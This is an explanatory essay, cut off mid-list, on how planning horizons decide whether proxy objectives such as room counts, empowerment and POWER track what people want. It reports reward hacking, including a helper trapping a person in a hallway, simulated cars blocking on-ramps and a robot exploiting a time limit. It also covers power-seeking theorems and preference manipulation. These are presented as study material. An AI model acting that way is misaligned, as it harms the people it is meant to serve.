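# How the planning horizon determines whether proxy objectives track what people want

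## Proxies, true reward and the four horizons involved

A proxy objective is something measurable that an AI system optimises in place of what people want. Designers use proxies because what people want is hard to write down, while clicks, money or open doors are easy to count. A system can score very well on a proxy and still serve people badly. How badly often depends on how far ahead the system looks, and "how far ahead" has several different meanings.

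Suppose a household robot, the helper, works in a house where one woman lives. Her bedroom opens onto the living room through a heavy door that only the helper can move. From the living room she can go to the kitchen, the porch or a hallway. The hallway leads to her study, and the study has a balcony. She wants to be in the study, but the helper isn't programmed with that goal. Its designers programmed it to give her options instead, measured as the number of rooms she could be in after one more move (counting the room she is already in). To score well, the helper has to open the bedroom door. Whether it then stands aside or blocks the hallway depends on its horizons.

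### Reward, policy, value and discounting

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error against a numerical score. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, set out its standard model, the Markov decision process. It has states (where the person is, where the helper stands, whether the door is open), actions the helper can take, and probabilities for which state comes next. It has a reward, a number attached to each action in each state. And it has a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, which shrinks rewards that come later. A policy is a rule for picking actions from states. The value of a policy is the total reward to expect from following it, with every further step multiplied by another γ:

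V = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …]

The true reward in the house is 1 for each step the person spends in her study and 0 otherwise. The room count also assigns a number to each state, so the same formula applies to it and the same training methods will maximise it just as effectively.

If every reward equals 1, the discounted sum is 1/(1−γ), so γ = 0.9 is said to count about 10 steps and γ = 0.99 about 100. The weight on later rewards falls gradually. At γ = 0.9, a reward loses half its weight in about 7 steps and still has about a third of it at step ten. At γ = 0.99, the halving takes about 69 steps. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) offers another interpretation, in which 1−γ is the chance that the whole interaction ends at the next step. It also distinguishes steps from seconds. For a robot that makes ten decisions a second, γ = 0.95 corresponds to about 20 steps, or two seconds.

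As γ rises, the best policy can change and then change back. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) describes a fork where the left branch gives an immediate reward of 10, while the right branch gives rewards of 0, 50 and −50 in successive steps. The right branch is worth 50γ − 50γ², which exceeds 10 only when γ is between roughly 0.28 and 0.72. Very short-sighted agents therefore go left, agents with intermediate horizons go right, and far-sighted agents go left. Someone who tested only two values of γ could easily get the trend backwards.

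### Four horizons

The look-ahead, n, is part of the proxy. It is the number of future moves allowed when counting the rooms a person can reach. The designers above chose n = 1. With n = 3, a person in the study with a clear hallway could reach all seven rooms of the house.

The optimisation horizon is the stretch of time over which the helper adds up its proxy scores, and the helper's own γ sets it. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) treats the choice of how to sum proxy rewards over time as separate from the fixed number of actions that defines the reward at each moment.

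They can favor opposite actions. Suppose the person has walked into the living room. If the helper stands aside, the count is 5 now (living room, bedroom, kitchen, porch, hallway), but it drops to 3 as she walks to her study and stays at 3 once she is there. If the helper blocks the hallway, she waits where she is and the count is 4 for as long as the helper stays there. Standing aside is worth 5 + 3γ/(1−γ). Blocking is worth 4/(1−γ), which is more when γ exceeds one half. So the myopic helper lets her through and the far-sighted one blocks the hallway.

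With a longer look-ahead of n = 3, every room is within three moves of every point on her route when the hallway is clear, so the count stays at 7. When the hallway is blocked, the count is 4, so the helper stands aside for any value of γ.

The house example is invented, but *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) reports the same pattern in a grid world, where a helper was trained to maximise another agent's options. With a short look-ahead and a high γ, the helper blocked the entrance to the dead end that held the other agent's goal. With a long look-ahead and a high γ, it kept out of the way.

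The evaluation horizon is the period over which the person's true reward counts. Suppose she is recovering from a broken hip. A helper that holds every door saves her effort this week but may leave her somewhat weaker by next spring, so whether it has helped depends on how long the evaluation horizon is. *POMRL* (2022), a study of planning, calls the discount factor used in planning "guidance" and the one used in judging the result "evaluation". The two need not match. Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, argue that a planner may do better with a shorter horizon even when the result is judged over a long one, because planning far ahead on a rough model of the world can do more harm than short-sightedness.

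Finally, episode length is how long a training run lasts before the simulator resets. People often mistake it for the objective's horizon, and it can accidentally become that. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated one-legged robot to travel forward. When the objective stopped at the time limit and the robot's inputs included the time remaining, it learned to throw itself forward at the end and fall over, because nothing after the limit counted. Another version treated each reset as an interruption and added the estimated value of the rewards that would have followed. That robot trained on episodes of only 200 steps and learned to hop for at least a million. If a door-holding helper were optimised only up to a reset at step 200, it would lose no reward by letting the door swing back on someone at step 201.

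Published results do not always vary these horizons separately. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) uses a single γ to set how far into the future the proxy reaches, how the helper sums the proxy, and how the main theorem counts the person's reward. Raising γ towards 1 lengthens all three horizons at once, so the theorem alone cannot show which of them is responsible for its result.

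### Three ways to track the true reward

Ideally, whenever one policy scored higher than another on the proxy, it would also earn more true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call such a proxy unhackable and proved that this condition is nearly impossible to meet. Across all policies, including randomised ones, it holds only if one of the two reward functions is constant or the proxy is a rescaling of the true reward, and anyone who could write down such a rescaling would not need a proxy. People therefore settle for various weaker conditions.

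One of these is correlation. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, ask whether proxy and true reward rise and fall together over the situations that come up under some ordinary "base" policy. Say that before any training the helper potters about the house, and the person's time divides like this, leaving out the moments she spends walking:

| Situation | Share of time | Rooms within 1 move | Rooms within 3 moves | True reward per step |
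|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind the closed bedroom door | 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| In the study, hallway clear | 45% | 3 | 7 | 1 |
| In the living room, hallway blocked | 5% | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The correlation between the one-move count and the true reward is about 0.80. Most people choosing a metric would be pleased with that.

A harsher test is to train the helper on the proxy as hard as possible and measure the person's true reward. With the one-move count and a γ above one half, the helper blocks the hallway for good. She never reaches the study and earns 0 per step, compared with 0.45 under the base policy, where the helper only potters about. Laidlaw and colleagues reserve the term reward hacking for this case, where a policy optimised for a correlated proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did. The correlation was real, but it described days when the helper stood in the hallway one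 time in twenty, and training made the helper stand there all day.

The same thing happens in a traffic simulator that Laidlaw and colleagues used, in which a few autonomous cars drive among many human drivers. The true reward is short commutes and the proxy is average speed. The two correlate under ordinary human driving. When trained on speed alone, the autonomous cars blocked the on-ramps, so the highway flowed freely while the cars on the ramps stood still. The true reward (the negative of total commute time, in thousands) fell from −2.3 under human-like driving to −57.4. The true reward fell below the base policy's level in all five settings they tried, including one with a language model trained on a learned model of human preferences.

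The remaining option is a proved bound: a guarantee, under stated assumptions, that true reward cannot fall below some function of the proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues proved one for correlated proxies. Measure gains over the base policy in standard deviations, and let r be the correlation. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

where χ² measures how far the new policy's mix of situations departs from the base policy's. In the house, always standing aside has a proxy gain of 0.89 and a χ² of 1.2, which guarantees a true gain of at least 0.28 (the actual gain is 1.11). Blocking has twice the proxy gain, 1.82. But it lives entirely in a situation that used to be rare, so χ² is 19 and the floor drops to −0.98; the actual result is −0.90. The bound certifies standing aside as an improvement and cannot certify blocking.

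This is an advantage over correlation alone, but a limited one. Designers who do not know the true reward do not know r either, and a lower bound on the true reward does not establish whether the proxy's best policy is close to the best one available.

### The proxies, and the claim to test

The room count is a crude measure similar to empowerment, which is the most information, in bits, that an agent's actions can carry about its later states. A person with high empowerment can bring about many different futures by acting differently. *AvE* (2020) proposed that an assistant should increase this control instead of trying to infer what the person wants. Effective empowerment is a similar quantity computed for the actions the person actually takes. POWER, a related measure, averages the best reward obtainable from a state over many possible reward functions.

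Novelty bonuses give an agent extra reward for observations it has seldom made, and information bonuses reward it for learning about how the world works. Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Wealth, as a proxy, stands for whatever the money could later buy.

None of these is much use in the next second. They are useful for what they make possible later, across a wide range of goals. This is the intuition behind the claim to be tested, that some proxies track true reward only over long horizons. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* states this most directly, claiming that effective empowerment is "a meaningful proxy for reward maximization" given a sufficiently long horizon.

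Human approval is another proxy. In usual chatbot training, people compare answers, a model learns to predict their judgements, and the chatbot trains on the predictions. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that this is in effect γ = 0, since each answer is scored alone. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) objects that such ratings reward answers that satisfy people in the moment and leave out delayed and cumulative consequences. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimising language models for well-being, says the practice persists because the outcomes people care about arrive late and are hard to observe at scale, whereas ratings and engagement data are plentiful.

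A longer horizon is not always better. The penned-in person is one counterexample. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives another, in which the proxy attaches a small reward to an intermediate step towards the real goal. The policy that maximises average proxy reward over the long run stops at that step and stays there. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) show in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that when a system can change what people want, a longer horizon can expose the delayed harm of clickbait, but it can also give the system enough time to gain reward by slowly reshaping someone's preferences.

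## Why different goals agree more when they look further ahead

The case for long horizons is that people with different final goals often do well to take the same next step. If only the next moment counts, they have little reason to agree, since each cares about a different immediate result. Over many steps, most of a choice's value comes from the options it leaves open, and these can be about equally valuable to people whose goals have nothing in common.

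### One town or a choice of three

A traveller must choose between two roads. The left road leads to a town where she will stay for good. The right road leads to a junction, where she spends one step before going to whichever of three towns she likes best and staying there for good. Her true reward at each step depends only on where she is. We don't know her tastes, so we draw her reward for each town and for the junction independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. In what share of draws is the right road better?

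Call the left town's reward L, the junction's J, and the best of the three right-hand towns B. The left road is worth L/(1−γ) and the right road is worth J + γB/(1−γ). Multiply both by 1−γ, and the right road is better when

L < (1−γ)J + γB

Because L is uniform between 0 and 1, the chance that it falls below some number x in that range is x itself. So the chance that the right road wins is just the average of the right-hand side. J averages 1/2. The largest of k uniform draws averages k/(k+1), so B averages 3/4. That gives

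share = (1−γ)/2 + 3γ/4 = 0.5 + 0.25γ

At γ = 0, the traveller compares one town with one junction and prefers each half the time. As γ approaches 1, the junction itself stops mattering, and she compares one town with the best of three.

With k towns on the right instead of three, the share becomes 0.5 + γ(k−1)/(2(k+1)):

| Towns on the right | γ = 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ near 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
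| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 58% | 65% | 67% |
| 3 | 50% | 62.5% | 72.5% | 75% |
| 9 | 50% | 70% | 86% | 90% |
| 99 | 50% | 74.5% | 94% | 99% |

A long horizon increases agreement only if one road leads to more towns than the other, and the size of the effect depends on the ratio between the two numbers. If the left road also led to a junction, with m towns beyond it, then for γ near 1 a share k/(k+m) of tastes would favor the right road, because each town is equally likely to be the best. Thirty towns against ten gives 75%, the same as three against one.

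Two travellers with independently drawn tastes choose the same road 50% of the time at γ = 0 and 62.5% of the time as γ nears 1 (98% if there are 99 towns on the right). Their tastes have not become more alike, though, and they still want different towns when they get there. So a helper that knows nothing about a traveller's tastes can make a decent guess about the road, but then has to leave the choice of town to her.

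Here γ discounts the traveller's true reward, so it sets the evaluation horizon. A helper that counted reachable towns would send every traveller right, and that choice would be correct more often as γ increased and later time in the towns counted for more. The helper's own look-ahead also matters, because with n = 1 it would see one place on each side and have no reason to prefer either.

### POWER

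Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, developed a general theory of this effect. Their formula for the POWER of a state s is:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1−γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the value of the best policy starting from state s, for one particular reward function. The definition subtracts R(s), the reward for already being in s, because the agent can no longer change it. E averages over reward functions, and the factor in front turns a total into a per-step figure, so POWER does not grow without limit as γ nears 1. The paper's everyday example of power is money, which helps with many goals.

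For the fork, the formula gives the left town a POWER of 1/2 and the junction a POWER of 3/4, whatever γ is. The horizon determines how much of that 0.25 gap the traveller gets. Her average gain per step from going right is 0.25γ. At γ = 0 she gains nothing, because she only experiences the junction.

In other environments, POWER depends on γ. Turner and colleagues describe a pair of states where the agent can stay in the first but has to leave the second after one step. If it prefers the second state, it can be there only every other step. With uniform rewards, the POWER of the first state is about 2/3 for γ near 0 and falls to 7/12 as γ nears 1. In a similar pair where the agent can stay in either state, POWER is 2/3 for every γ. On average, a very short-sighted agent would do about equally well in the two pairs, and a far-sighted one would do better in the pair where it can stay in either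 state.

### The theorem on optimal policies

Real goals are not drawn uniformly at random, so an average over uniform draws is limited evidence about them. Turner and colleagues avoid choosing a distribution in their main results. They take any reward function, consider its permutations (every way of assigning the same numbers to different states), and count how many make each action optimal.

Suppose an agent can take action A or action B, and some relabelling that swaps states in pairs turns every course of events available after B into one available after A. Then A offers a copy of everything B offers, and perhaps more. If the agent also cannot reach the states beyond A and B by any other action, then at least as many permutations favour A as favour B for every γ from 0 to 1. If, in addition, A offers something extra that would be the best course for some reward function, then more permutations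 favour A than B for every γ strictly between 0 and 1.

The proof is a matching argument. If an assignment of rewards makes B strictly better, swapping the rewards of the paired states makes A strictly better. Each permutation of the rewards that favors B therefore has its own partner that favors A, so permutations favoring B can never be the majority.

The fork does not satisfy this condition. If the traveller goes left, she settles at once, but if she goes right, she has to pass through the junction first, and renaming the places does not remove that step. If she could also settle at the junction, the condition would hold for every γ. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that such exact symmetries are hard to find, and their more widely applicable theorem covers only γ = 1.

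At γ = 1 the agent maximises its average reward over an endless future. States it only passes through don't affect that average, so the symmetry condition now concerns only the possible endings, which are final states or cycles the agent can repeat forever. If one set of endings contains a copy of another, and neither overlaps with the remaining endings, then at least as many permutations favour ending up in the first set as in the second. The fork meets this condition, with three endings on one side and one on the other. Pac-Man does too, because being caught by a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of other endings open. Most reward functions over Pac-Man's states therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them are nothing like the game's real score.

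No real agent has γ exactly equal to 1. Turner and colleagues prove that POWER changes continuously with γ, so an action that leads to strictly more POWER at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1. They leave to future work whether the same holds for the share of reward functions that make an action optimal. How close γ must be depends on the environment. An agent that needs 500 steps to reach the larger set of endings gets little from it at γ = 0.99, because rewards that far away are discounted to less than a hundredth of their original size.

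An action can lead to more POWER and still be worse for most goals. In an example from Turner and colleagues, going north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4, and going northeast leads to one with a POWER of 2/3. Yet going northeast is optimal for two thirds of reward functions, even as γ nears 1. This can happen because POWER is an average, so a large gain for a few goals can outweigh a small loss for many. The losses are small here because the northern state can reach every ending that the northeastern one can. For most goals, going north is a detour that doesn't lower the long-run average reward. A helper that always maximised a person's POWER here would mildly inconvenience most people and greatly help the rest.

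### POWER in mazes

Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, and Simon Suo computed how POWER in grid mazes changes with the planning horizon. They drew each cell's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, solved for the best policy under each set of rewards, and averaged the results.

One comparison is between two junctions in the same maze, where the agent can move in three directions or stay put. The far corner of the maze is at least 10 steps from the first junction, while nothing is more than 7 steps from the second. For a very short-sighted agent, all junctions have about the same POWER, corridors have less, and dead ends have the least, wherever they are in the maze. For a far-sighted agent, the second, more central junction has clearly more POWER than the first.

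As γ increased from 0.01 to 0.99, high POWER gradually shifted from many scattered local junctions to a few cells near the middle. The same thing happened on an irregular grid of 220 cells. Harris suggests that far-sighted agents might compete for the few high-POWER cells, a possibility explored in later two-agent experiments.

The right quantity for a proxy to measure therefore depends on the horizon. The number of exits next to a person is a reasonable measure of how well placed she is for the next step or two. Over a longer period, her distance from everything else is a better measure, and a helper that kept counting exits could leave her in a remote corner, at a junction with many exits.

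However, the colours in the sweep exaggerate the differences in POWER between cells, because Harris scaled them separately for each value of γ, from the lowest POWER in the maze to the highest. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can step back and forth between two states, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, then the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1−γ. At γ = 0.99, neighbouring cells in a maze where the agent can retrace its steps differ by at most 0.01, and cells ten moves apart by at most 0.1. A far-sighted agent prefers the centre but loses little by starting elsewhere, because it has plenty of time to walk. The traveller at the fork can't turn back, and the gap between her two roads stays at 0.25 however long the horizon. Long horizons therefore make goals agree strongly about choices that are hard to undo, but only weakly about other choices.

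### Random evaluations in chess

Unlike these examples, chess has a true reward that people care about, which is winning. An experiment from the 1990s used chess to test something very close to the claim about random goals.

A chess program usually looks some number of moves ahead, scores each position it reaches by how good it seems, and works backwards. It assumes that it will choose the moves with the highest scores and that its opponent will choose those with the lowest. This is called minimax search, and one move by one side is called a ply. Beal and Smith (1994) replaced the scores with random numbers. A program that looked one ply ahead then played at random, but its strength rose rapidly as they increased the search depth, even though the scores contained no knowledge of chess.

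This happens because, as at the fork, the best of many random numbers tends to be higher than the best of a few, and the worst of many tends to be lower. Suppose a program searching two plies deep can play a move that leaves its opponent 2 replies or one that leaves 10. It scores each move by the lowest random score among the replies. The lowest of all 12 scores is equally likely to belong to any reply, so it has a 10/12 chance of being among the 10, and the program therefore picks the move that leaves only 2 replies 83% of the time. With a third ply, the search also favours positions where the program itself will have many moves. The program therefore pursues mobility, which in chess tends to go with winning.

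Beal gave this explanation himself in Kaindl and Beal (1994), *An Answer*, a published exchange with a reader. He thought the effect would appear in nearly every game people like to play, but he pointed out a difficulty with Go. The number of legal moves in Go is roughly the number of empty points on the board, which shrinks steadily and is the same for both players, so random scores would provide almost no useful information. He expected the benefit to return if the score also included captured stones, though he had not tried it.

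Levene and Fenner proved part of the explanation in *The Effect of Mobility on Minimaxing of Game Trees with Random Leaf Values* (2001). They simplified the game so that, after a given first move, all positions at the same depth offer the same number of moves. One first move dominates another if, at every depth searched, it leaves the opponent with no more choices and the player with no fewer. They showed that random scoring picks a dominating move at least as often as the move it dominates, and more often if the numbers of choices differ at any depth. In one three-ply example with only two possible scores, the dominating move was best or tied for best 90% of the time, compared with 56% for the other move.

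They also showed that searching deeper does not always help. Their guarantee requires at least two additional plies and a wide enough range of scores. In those plies, good moves must also lead to much more freedom for the player, and bad moves to much more freedom for the opponent. Without this difference in freedom, the results can be fragile. In a variant of the same example, the program's preference between the two moves reversed when the number of possible scores went from two to three.

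Early theory had predicted that looking ahead would make things worse. As Beal (1999), in *The Nature of Minimax Search*, recounts, he and others analysed simplified games in the late 1970s and early 1980s and found that deeper search should slightly degrade the program's judgement, which flatly contradicted experience. Those models gave every position the same number of moves. Levene and Fenner note that in such a game random scoring has no preference between moves at any depth, just as the traveller has no reason to prefer a road with one town to another road with one town. (Beal's own correction was different: he assumed that neighbouring positions tend to have similar values.)

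The chess result is good evidence that a preference shared by many random goals can serve a particular goal nobody programmed in, and that it does so better with more look-ahead. But the comparison is only with random moves, and a player can be much better than random and still be very bad at chess.

### Objections

The philosopher David Thorstad examined the theorem and others like it in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024). He criticizes the argument that advanced AI systems are likely to seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. As he argues, the theorem is far from establishing that conclusion, and Turner and colleagues themselves write that they have not proved that superintelligent agents will seek power. But several of his points also apply to the weaker claim that options are a good proxy for what a person wants.

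Something can be useful for a goal without being worth pursuing. Thorstad writes that money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. A defender could reply that a helper needs only the weaker claim that options are useful. I think this reply is incomplete, and the fork shows why.

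The traveller uses one extra step at the junction to gain more options, and over a long horizon the loss of that step hardly matters. Robbing a bank also gives a person more options, but the harm lasts as long as the money does. When gaining an option does lasting damage to something else the person values, a longer horizon increases the damage along with the benefit, and a proxy that counts only options leaves the damage out.

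Another objection is that the result depends on how we describe the states. Thorstad imagines replacing the single "shut down" state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it only does harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of everything available elsewhere, and the theorem then implies that most reward functions favour going in. The same problem arises at the fork if we describe the left town as nine separate final states, one for each house the traveller might live in, and draw a reward for each. For γ near 1, the share of tastes that favour the right road then drops from 75% to 3/12, or 25%, even though the town itself hasn't changed.

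One reply is that a sensible agent would see that the nine houses are nearly the same and value them nearly equally. If their rewards are identical, the share goes back to 75%. Thorstad has considerable sympathy with this reply, but points out that it gives up the argument's original appeal, which was that it reached a conclusion by counting states without assuming anything about how agents value them. Someone designing a proxy can accept that loss, but they have to know something about which differences people care about before counting anything, because a count of rooms, for example, treats a broom cupboard and a study alike.

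The hardest objection to answer is that human goals are not a random sample of mathematical reward functions. Thorstad imagines an agent who could help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Most ways to shuffle the true moral values among those four acts rank another act above helping, but that gives us no reason to expect a moderately decent agent not to help. Turner and colleagues accept that counting permutations gives each one equal weight, while designers try to choose good reward functions. They add that it may still be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking.

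The mismatch between human goals and random ones can work in either direction. Nearly everybody wants to stay alive and be able to move around, so on some questions human goals agree far more than random ones do. On others, they agree on the option that leads to fewer outcomes. If most travellers have family in the left-hand town and prefer it to everywhere else, the right-hand road is the worse choice for them at every γ, however many towns lie beyond the junction. A longer horizon helps only people whose goals might plausibly lie among the extra options.

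A person may also have options she can't use. POWER assumes the best possible policy for every goal, so, as Turner and colleagues note, anyone who can buy a lottery ticket has the power to win in this sense. They describe an environment with an astronomical number of actions. In one state, half of the actions lead to one ending and half to another. In a second state, nearly all of the actions lead to a single ending, and two particular actions, which nobody would find by trial and error, lead to two other endings. With uniform rewards and γ near 1, the second state has the higher POWER, 3/4 against 2/3. But an agent that never finds the two special actions can expect only 1/2 there, so it is better off in the first state. Turner and colleagues therefore define a second version of POWER that uses the best policy the agent knows instead of the best possible one. A longer horizon gives a person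 more time to find the hidden actions, but with that many to try, no realistic horizon would be long enough.

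## How empowerment changes with the number of steps it looks ahead

Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can change what the agent will observe n steps later. Unlike POWER, it doesn't require choosing which reward functions to average over, but the designer still has to pick the look-ahead n. That choice affects which places score well and whether the scores differ at all.

### Empowerment as channel capacity

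Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, took their definition of empowerment from communication theory, in which a sender transmits a signal and a receiver gets a signal that may differ from it. Mutual information is how much you learn, on average, about the sent signal from the received one. Suppose someone sets a light switch by tossing a coin, and you can see only the lamp. If the lamp always follows the switch, you get one bit, which is enough to settle a question with two equally likely answers. If the lamp is broken, you get zero bits. If it does the opposite of the switch one time in ten, you get 0.53 bits.

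The amount also depends on how the sender uses the line, since someone who nearly always leaves the switch up conveys very little. Channel capacity is the mutual information under the best possible use. For empowerment, the signal sent is the agent's next n actions, and the signal received is the state it observes afterwards:

Eₙ(s) = max over p of I(A₁, …, Aₙ ; Sₙ | s)

Here s is the current state, I is mutual information, and p assigns a probability to every sequence of n actions. The maximisation only scores the state, and the agent doesn't have to choose its actions using the p that achieves the maximum.

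If every action has a certain result, the formula reduces to counting. Knowing the actions then leaves no doubt about the end state, so the mutual information equals the uncertainty about the end state, which is greatest when all reachable states are equally likely. That gives

Eₙ(s) = log₂(number of states the agent can be in after n steps)

Each doubling of that number adds one bit, but the true reward gained from an extra bit varies. For the traveller at the fork, the best of k towns was worth k/(k+1) on average. Going from one town to two adds one bit and raises that average from 0.50 to 0.67. Going from 50 to 100 also adds one bit, but raises the average only from 0.98 to 0.99.

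When the results of actions are uncertain, maximising empowerment and maximising the number of reachable places can lead to different choices. In *General Self-Motivation and Strategy Identification*, Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv put an agent on top of a wall between two rooms. In the eastern room, there was a 50% chance in each run that all four direction controls would be switched around, so that "north" moved the agent south, for example. The agent could still reach as many cells there, so a program that maximised the number of reachable cells hardly changed its choices, but a program based on empowerment went west in all 1,000 runs.

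### From one step to a hundred

Suppose an agent on a grid can move to any of the four neighbouring cells or stay where it is. In n steps, it can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells in the open and 2n + 1 cells in a long corridor one cell wide. With one step, it can reach 5 cells in the open and 3 in the corridor, which gives an empowerment of 2.32 and 1.58 bits. With three steps, it can reach 25 and 7 cells, which gives 4.64 and 2.81 bits.

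One-step empowerment depends only on the walls right next to the agent. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) point out in *Empowerment* that an agent in a locked room can therefore score the same as one in an open field. From the middle of a locked 3×3 room, an agent can reach 5 squares in one step, the same number as in the field. With n = 2 it can reach 9 squares in the room and 13 in the field, and with n = 10 it can reach 9 and 221. A helper that maximised a prisoner's one-step empowerment would gain nothing by unlocking the door while she stood in the middle of such a room.

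With a very long look-ahead, empowerment can become the same at every position. In a closed 5×5 room, an agent at the centre can reach 13 cells in two steps, while one in a corner can reach 6. In four steps, they can reach 25 and 15. With eight or more steps, an agent can reach all 25 cells from anywhere in the room, so every cell scores 4.64 bits.

Klyubin and colleagues computed the scores for a 10×10 maze at four look-aheads, and Salge and colleagues later discussed what happens at 100 steps. Converting their figures back to numbers of cells gives:

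| Look-ahead | Fewest cells in reach | Most cells in reach | Gap in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 1.32 |
| 2 | 3 | 13 | 2.12 |
| 5 | 11 | 46 | 2.06 |
| 10 | about 23 | 85 | 1.91 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

When empowerment looks 100 steps ahead (n = 100), it gives the agent no reason to prefer one cell over another. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because beings who can do anything from anywhere have no reason to care where they are.

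However, the scores become equal only among places the agent can travel between in both directions. At the fork, the traveller can't turn back, so the junction scores 1.58 bits (three towns) and the left-hand town scores 0 at every look-ahead. In a deterministic world, empowerment with a long enough look-ahead therefore reflects permanent losses of options but not temporary inconvenience. Similarly, POWER for γ near 1 was almost equal across a maze where the agent could retrace its steps.

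Whether empowerment flattens also depends on what the designer counts as an outcome. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses a version that counts the whole path as the outcome and lets the agent choose each action after seeing the results of the previous ones. In the 5×5 room, this version never goes flat, because an agent at the centre has more distinct paths open to it than one in a corner. The centre's advantage approaches 2 bits as the look-ahead grows. But Salge and colleagues note that if the agent's sensors also recorded every action it had taken, each sequence of actions would be a separate outcome and all cells would tie again.

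### Local counts and global position

Empowerment computed over a moderate number of steps can also reflect the layout beyond that range. In the maze, Klyubin and colleagues found that cells with high 10-step empowerment tended to be closer, on average, to all the other cells, including those more than ten steps away.

*On Preferred States of Agents* (Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) tested this in two larger worlds by comparing empowerment with closeness centrality, a standard measure of how short the routes are from a point in a network to all the others. One world was a grid with a single box that the agent could push, represented as a network of 419,121 states, each a combination of agent and box positions. Empowerment at 3, 5 and 7 steps correlated strongly with centrality when the agent was close enough to reach the box. When the box was out of range, empowerment was the same everywhere,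 although centrality still varied.

The other world was an artificial network of 400,000 nodes in which a few hubs had very many connections. Among the best-connected nodes, empowerment correlated strongly with centrality at a look-ahead of n = 2, and more strongly at n = 3. As n rose towards 7, the correlation weakened for these nodes because they could all reach nearly every other node. The useful range of n is therefore much lower in a densely connected world than in a sparse one.

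For an unknown world, Anthony and colleagues suggest starting with the lowest possible n and raising it only if the agent can't see any differences in its freedom. This would work badly in the maze, because scores there already differ at n = 1. The agent would stop at that n, where its score depends only on the number of adjacent walls.

Nobody has worked out in general which worlds allow a local count to substitute for global position. Salge and colleagues point out that the world can change completely just beyond the look-ahead. Two corridors that look identical for five steps have the same 5-step empowerment at their entrances, even if one then opens into a city and the other ends at a wall.

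### Varying the look-ahead during training

Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, measured how the look-ahead affects an agent's later learning. Their agent moved around a grid in episodes of 32 steps. They mapped the empowerment of every cell at 1, 3, 5 and 32 steps. At 32 steps, empowerment was almost the same in every cell.

They then trained agents in two stages. During pre-training, the agent's reward at each step was the empowerment of the cell it was in, so it learned to seek out high-scoring cells. During fine-tuning, they replaced this with a reward for reaching a particular goal cell and recorded how quickly the agent learned. They repeated the fine-tuning for every goal in the grid, for a total of 835 runs for each algorithm they tested this way.

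Schneider and colleagues compared look-aheads using REINFORCE, a simple learning algorithm that makes actions more likely when high reward follows them. Pre-trained agents consistently learned faster than agents trained from scratch. This advantage was largest at an intermediate look-ahead, and they conclude that the best length depends on the environment. Because they kept the discount factor γ at 0.99, these differences come from the look-ahead and not from how much weight the agent gave to later rewards.

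To avoid having to find the best n for each environment, they proposed discounted empowerment, which adds up the scores for many look-aheads and gives the longer ones less weight:

E_λ(s) = E₁(s) + λE₂(s) + λ²E₃(s) + …

Discounted empowerment included look-aheads up to about the length of an episode, weighted using λ = 0.95. (A separate discount, γ, weights the proxy's rewards over time.) This proxy did well without any tuning of the look-ahead length n, and the results hardly depended on λ.

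The closed 5×5 room shows why this could work. From n = 8 on, every cell has the same score, so extending the sum, even to hundreds of steps, adds the same amount to every cell and doesn't affect the ranking. The centre's lead over a corner comes entirely from the first seven terms and is 3.9 bits with λ = 0.95 and 3.5 bits with λ = 0.9.

Pre-training helped less with stronger learning algorithms. Schneider and colleagues saw no clear improvement, but no harm either, with PPO, which limits how far the policy can change in each update. With DQN, which learns the value of each action, pre-training sped up learning and somewhat improved the final result. They explain that empowerment makes learning less erratic, which PPO and DQN already do in other ways. They did not repeat the comparison of look-aheads with these algorithms. On a grid with random slips, they tested only n = 5, which again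 beat starting from scratch.

This experiment measured how quickly an agent learns its own later tasks, with every cell in the grid counting equally as a goal. It involved no people, so it is not evidence that raising a person's empowerment at an intermediate look-ahead would benefit them. If a person's goals were all in one corner of the grid, the cells that were best on average could be poor places for them to start.

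### Soft-horizon empowerment

Increasing n does not fix every problem with a short look-ahead. In the same work as the two-room test, Anthony and colleagues had an agent play a simplified Pac-Man with three ghosts and no pills to collect. With ordinary empowerment, raising n from 1 to 4 made no difference to how long the agent survived. Ordinary empowerment counts the states the agent could be in after n steps, and being dead in one place counts as much as being alive in another. The agent therefore had no reason to avoid plans that ended in its death.

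Their alternative, soft-horizon empowerment, adds a further look-ahead of m steps and works as follows:

1. List the possible plans for the next n steps.
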